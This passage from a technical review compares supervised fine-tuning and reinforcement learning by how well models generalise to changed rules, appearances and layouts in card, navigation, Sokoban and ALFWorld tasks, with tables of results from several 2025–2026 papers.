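In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of changing the rules and appearance of two tasks. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model with SFT on expert answers, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each.

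In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets, such as an instruction to turn at a named restaurant. It gave its turns as compass directions in training and as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images.

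To change the appearance between training and testing, the researchers trained on black cards and tested on red ones. They did the same with streets, training in New York and testing on 18 routes in nine cities.

| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets in text, new rule (single steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
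| Streets in images, new rule (single steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL raised the score and SFT lowered it in every test, but by very different amounts. Under the new card rule, the RL student gained about three points and still failed on roughly 85% of hands. In the image version of the street task, it got 45% of individual steps right under the new rule. At that accuracy, a ten-step route would succeed about three times in 10,000, and neither kind of training got more than 1% of whole routes right. The scores for new cities correspond to 3 of the 18 routes for the starting model, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL, a loss of one route and a gain of 11.

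Some of RL's advantage in the card game depended on retries. After each mistake, a checking program told the model what was wrong, and the model tried again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL improved the new-rule score in the text version by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts. They also tried SFT on recordings that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but the new-rule score still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from its data. However, those recordings made the mistakes more varied without making the rules more varied.

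In the street task, the two kinds of training were also similar in that both students learned from the same expert routes. The imitation student copied the expert's answers. The RL student wrote its own answers, earning 1 at each point if the action was correct and losing 1 if it was wrong.

### How much imitation to do before RL

The RL-trained models needed the initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling replies from which the checker could not extract an answer, so it got little useful reward to learn from. SFT taught it the required format. Chu and colleagues note that a model that already follows instructions well may not need this stage.

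Too much SFT was also a problem. In the image version of the street task, RL started from a model that had copied the expert for so long that fewer than 1% of its steps were right under the new rule. RL did not restore its performance, and the model kept following the training rule. RL used that same rule, so the model could earn rewards without going back to reading the instructions. Imitation has to last long enough for the model to earn rewards in RL, but too much of it can do damage that doesn't show up in the training reward.

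### Students that ignore their instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never changed. They tested models of seven and eight billion parameters on a version of the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Sokoban, the student trained with moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right". One test changed the prompt so that the student had to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead.

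The student failed completely, so the researchers built a test in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The student solved 93% of the puzzles, which showed that it could still find the right moves but ignored the instruction about how to write them.

They then varied the names of the moves, using four random words in each training example. They also tried demonstrations that included worked-out reasoning. These results are for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

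| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid with two boxes | Numbers requested, old words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on moves, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varying the names solved the problem with renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles, which also needed the reasoning. With both changes, SFT did better than RL on every Sokoban test.

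The comparison favours SFT in some ways, though. The RL student apparently did not train with varied names. When SFT on reasoning was trained without them, it averaged 58% over three ways of renaming the moves, and RL averaged 67%. The reasoning came from a larger model that had already learned each task by RL, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct answers. In Sokoban, RL rewarded the student for matching a search program's move, not for solving the puzzle. They chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test variants, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

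### Staying close to the original model

A language model can follow instructions before it trains on Sokoban, so a student that ignores them after training has lost an earlier skill. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and RL make models forget. They trained dozens of models on mathematics, science questions, tool use or a robot task, then tested them on unrelated skills. Among models that scored the same on the new task, those trained with RL had forgotten less.

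The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A toy experiment helps explain why SFT can move it further. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for an even digit, it initially answers "2" 40% of the time, "4" 10% of the time and an odd digit the other 50%. If RL raises the probabilities of the two correct answers in proportion, they end at 80% and 20%, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 2, or 0.69. If SFT instead trains the network to copy perfectly demonstrations that always answer "4", it is also always correct, but the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30.

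The researchers next designed demonstrations that were always correct and as close as possible to the network's original answers. SFT on these caused less forgetting than RL, while SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL itself. SFT and RL therefore still differed when the demonstrations were ordinary, but the difference came from the answers the network learned from, not from the cloning loss. The researchers measured how well the network kept old skills, not how well it handled new scenarios. The results are relevant to changed instructions mainly because reading instructions is one of those old skills.

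### Varied demonstrations and longer training

Several papers from 2026 kept ordinary SFT but changed the data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that RL usually gives a student many more attempts to learn from. When they gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had used, it generalised much better, and when they matched the total number of attempts, it generalised as well as RL. SFT generalised better than RL when the solutions came from several sources instead of all from a larger model.

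The kind of variety also matters when RL follows. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, chose demonstrations that reached correct answers by different sequences of steps. On environments absent from the SFT data, this raised by 16.9 points the share of problems that a seven-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight tries. The model was slightly less accurate when RL began, but it had a mix of successes and failures on more questions, which gave it more to learn from during GRPO.

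Stopping SFT too soon can make it look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that during SFT on long reasoning, performance on subjects outside the training data first fell, then rose above the original model's. The improvement required good data and a capable model, and weaker models may have copied the length of the reasoning without its substance. Chu and colleagues found lasting harm from long SFT, but their demonstrations used one fixed rule.

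*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still finds that reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in vision-language models, and it filters the SFT data to reduce the gap. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents kept the knowledge they gained from SFT even after RL on other subjects, but SFT could harm performance more than RL did on subjects not covered in training.

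### Copying a policy that learned from reward

The strongest result for imitation comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*. They trained a two-billion-parameter teacher by RL on the household games of ALFWorld, where it chose each command from a menu. The students, older models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, learned by behavioural cloning from 15,224 of the teacher's decisions, all from games it won.

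The teacher solved 98.5% of 134 unseen games. After imitation alone, the seven-billion-parameter student solved all 134, and the smaller student solved all 134 in one run and 133 in another. With RL and no teacher, the larger student reached 90.3% and the smaller one 79.9% and 85.1%. So the cloning loss that left Lin and colleagues' student at 0% on renamed moves can also produce a student that solves almost every new game.

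Reward still played a part, because the teacher had learned from it and the researchers used it to discard failed games. In an arithmetic game, this filtering helped a student score 69.3%, compared with its teacher's 67.4%. The ALFWorld students also saw the same information as their teacher, including a program-generated summary of what earlier steps had revealed, so there was no imitation gap. In a later experiment, a student that wrote its commands as text solved all of the unseen games with the summary and 90.5% of them without it. Good demonstrations seem to have mattered more than the choice of loss, but the unseen games used the same rules and kinds of command as the training games.

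The advantage of imitation was smaller in Sokoban. Students trained on a 6 by 6 grid with one box solved about 76% of puzzles on that grid, whether they imitated a teacher before RL or used RL alone for longer. On an 8 by 8 grid with two boxes, the students that had imitated a teacher scored about 21%, and those that had used RL alone scored about 29%. But students trained only by imitating a better teacher, which scored 35.9% on the larger grid, scored 29.5% and 34.4% there, so they had evidently learned most of its ability to handle larger puzzles.

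A test layout that is supposed to be new may already be in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that 246 of their 512 ordinary Sokoban test puzzles were exact copies of puzzles in the training pool. For a version with images, they built a test without exact copies, but it still included rotated and mirrored copies.

| Training with images | Original test | Without exact copies |
|---|---|---|
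| RL alone | 83.7% | 76.7% |
| Imitation alone | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Imitation, then RL | 85.9% | 81.2% |

Combining the two signals helped more on the test with copies removed. Removing the copies also left a larger share of unusual puzzles, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

Szot and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. With the same number of episodes, RL did better than imitating a fully trained version of the same robot policy. The two studies differ in their models, inputs and teachers, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

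### How an advisor's rule carries over

An advisor can help in new scenarios by settling choices that the training reward leaves open. Suppose either key opens the door in every training room, and the advisor recommends the key that matches the door's colour with probability 0.9. Both keys earn the same reward, so the best student keeps the advisor's nine-to-one preference at any positive adherence weight, as with the tie in the opening section. If a later room accepts only the matching key, this student picks it 90% of the time. A student trained on reward alone may have learned to take the nearest key, which always worked in training. It would then fail in the new room whenever the wrong key is nearer.

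A wrong rule carries over in the same way. If the advisor prefers the red key whatever the colour of the door, the student picks the wrong key 90% of the time at a blue door that needs the blue one. Reward could not correct this rule at any positive weight on the advice, because following the rule never lowered the reward in training. To correct it, the training rooms have to include doors that only one key opens.

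Even with the advice, it is sometimes unclear which rule the student will learn. If every training door is blue, "take the key that matches the door" and "take the blue key" lead to the same moves, so a student that copies only the moves could learn either rule. If it also copies the advisor's reasoning, "the door is blue, so I need the blue key", it at least practises checking the door's colour.

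Results from the card game of Lin and colleagues fit this account. When jacks, queens and kings counted as 12, a value absent from training, the Qwen student trained on answers alone scored 7%, compared with 85% for the one trained on reasoning and 82% for RL after a short period of SFT on reasoning. Training on reward alone does not guarantee that a model learns general rules. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained by RL did well on harder tasks in a familiar environment but less well in unfamiliar ones, especially where the background knowledge or the format of observations and actions differed.

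### Varying the weight and testing on new scenarios

To measure how the balance affects generalisation, researchers would have to train students at several adherence weights, with the same reward, and test each on all four kinds of novelty. Lin and colleagues came close to this in an additional experiment, where they added a KL penalty to SFT and varied its weight α. A higher α makes the demonstrations count for less, but it does so by pulling the student back toward the model it started from, and the loss has no reward term.

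The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty. For Sokoban, the paper prints identical results for both models at the two intermediate weights, apparently by mistake. The new-rule result for Sokoban is an average over three ways of renaming the moves. In the card game, the new rule gives jacks, queens and kings a value of 5.

| Model and task | Familiar, α = 0 | Familiar, α = 0.5 | New rule, α = 0 | New rule, α = 0.5 |
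|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 78% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen, Sokoban | 99% | 95% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Llama, cards | 71% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen, cards | 61% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

Weakening the influence of the demonstrations clearly helped in only one of the four cases, and it lowered the score on familiar problems in all four. Varied prompts worked much better.

In RELAY, TGPO and MENTOR, which combine advice with reward, fading the pull toward the advice led to higher scores on new questions than keeping it constant. Those questions resembled the training ones, so this is evidence about something like new layouts, not about changed rules. Chu and colleagues tested changed rules after different amounts of imitation, but they tried RL without SFT in the card game and RL after too much SFT in the street task, so their results don't show how much imitation is best for either task.
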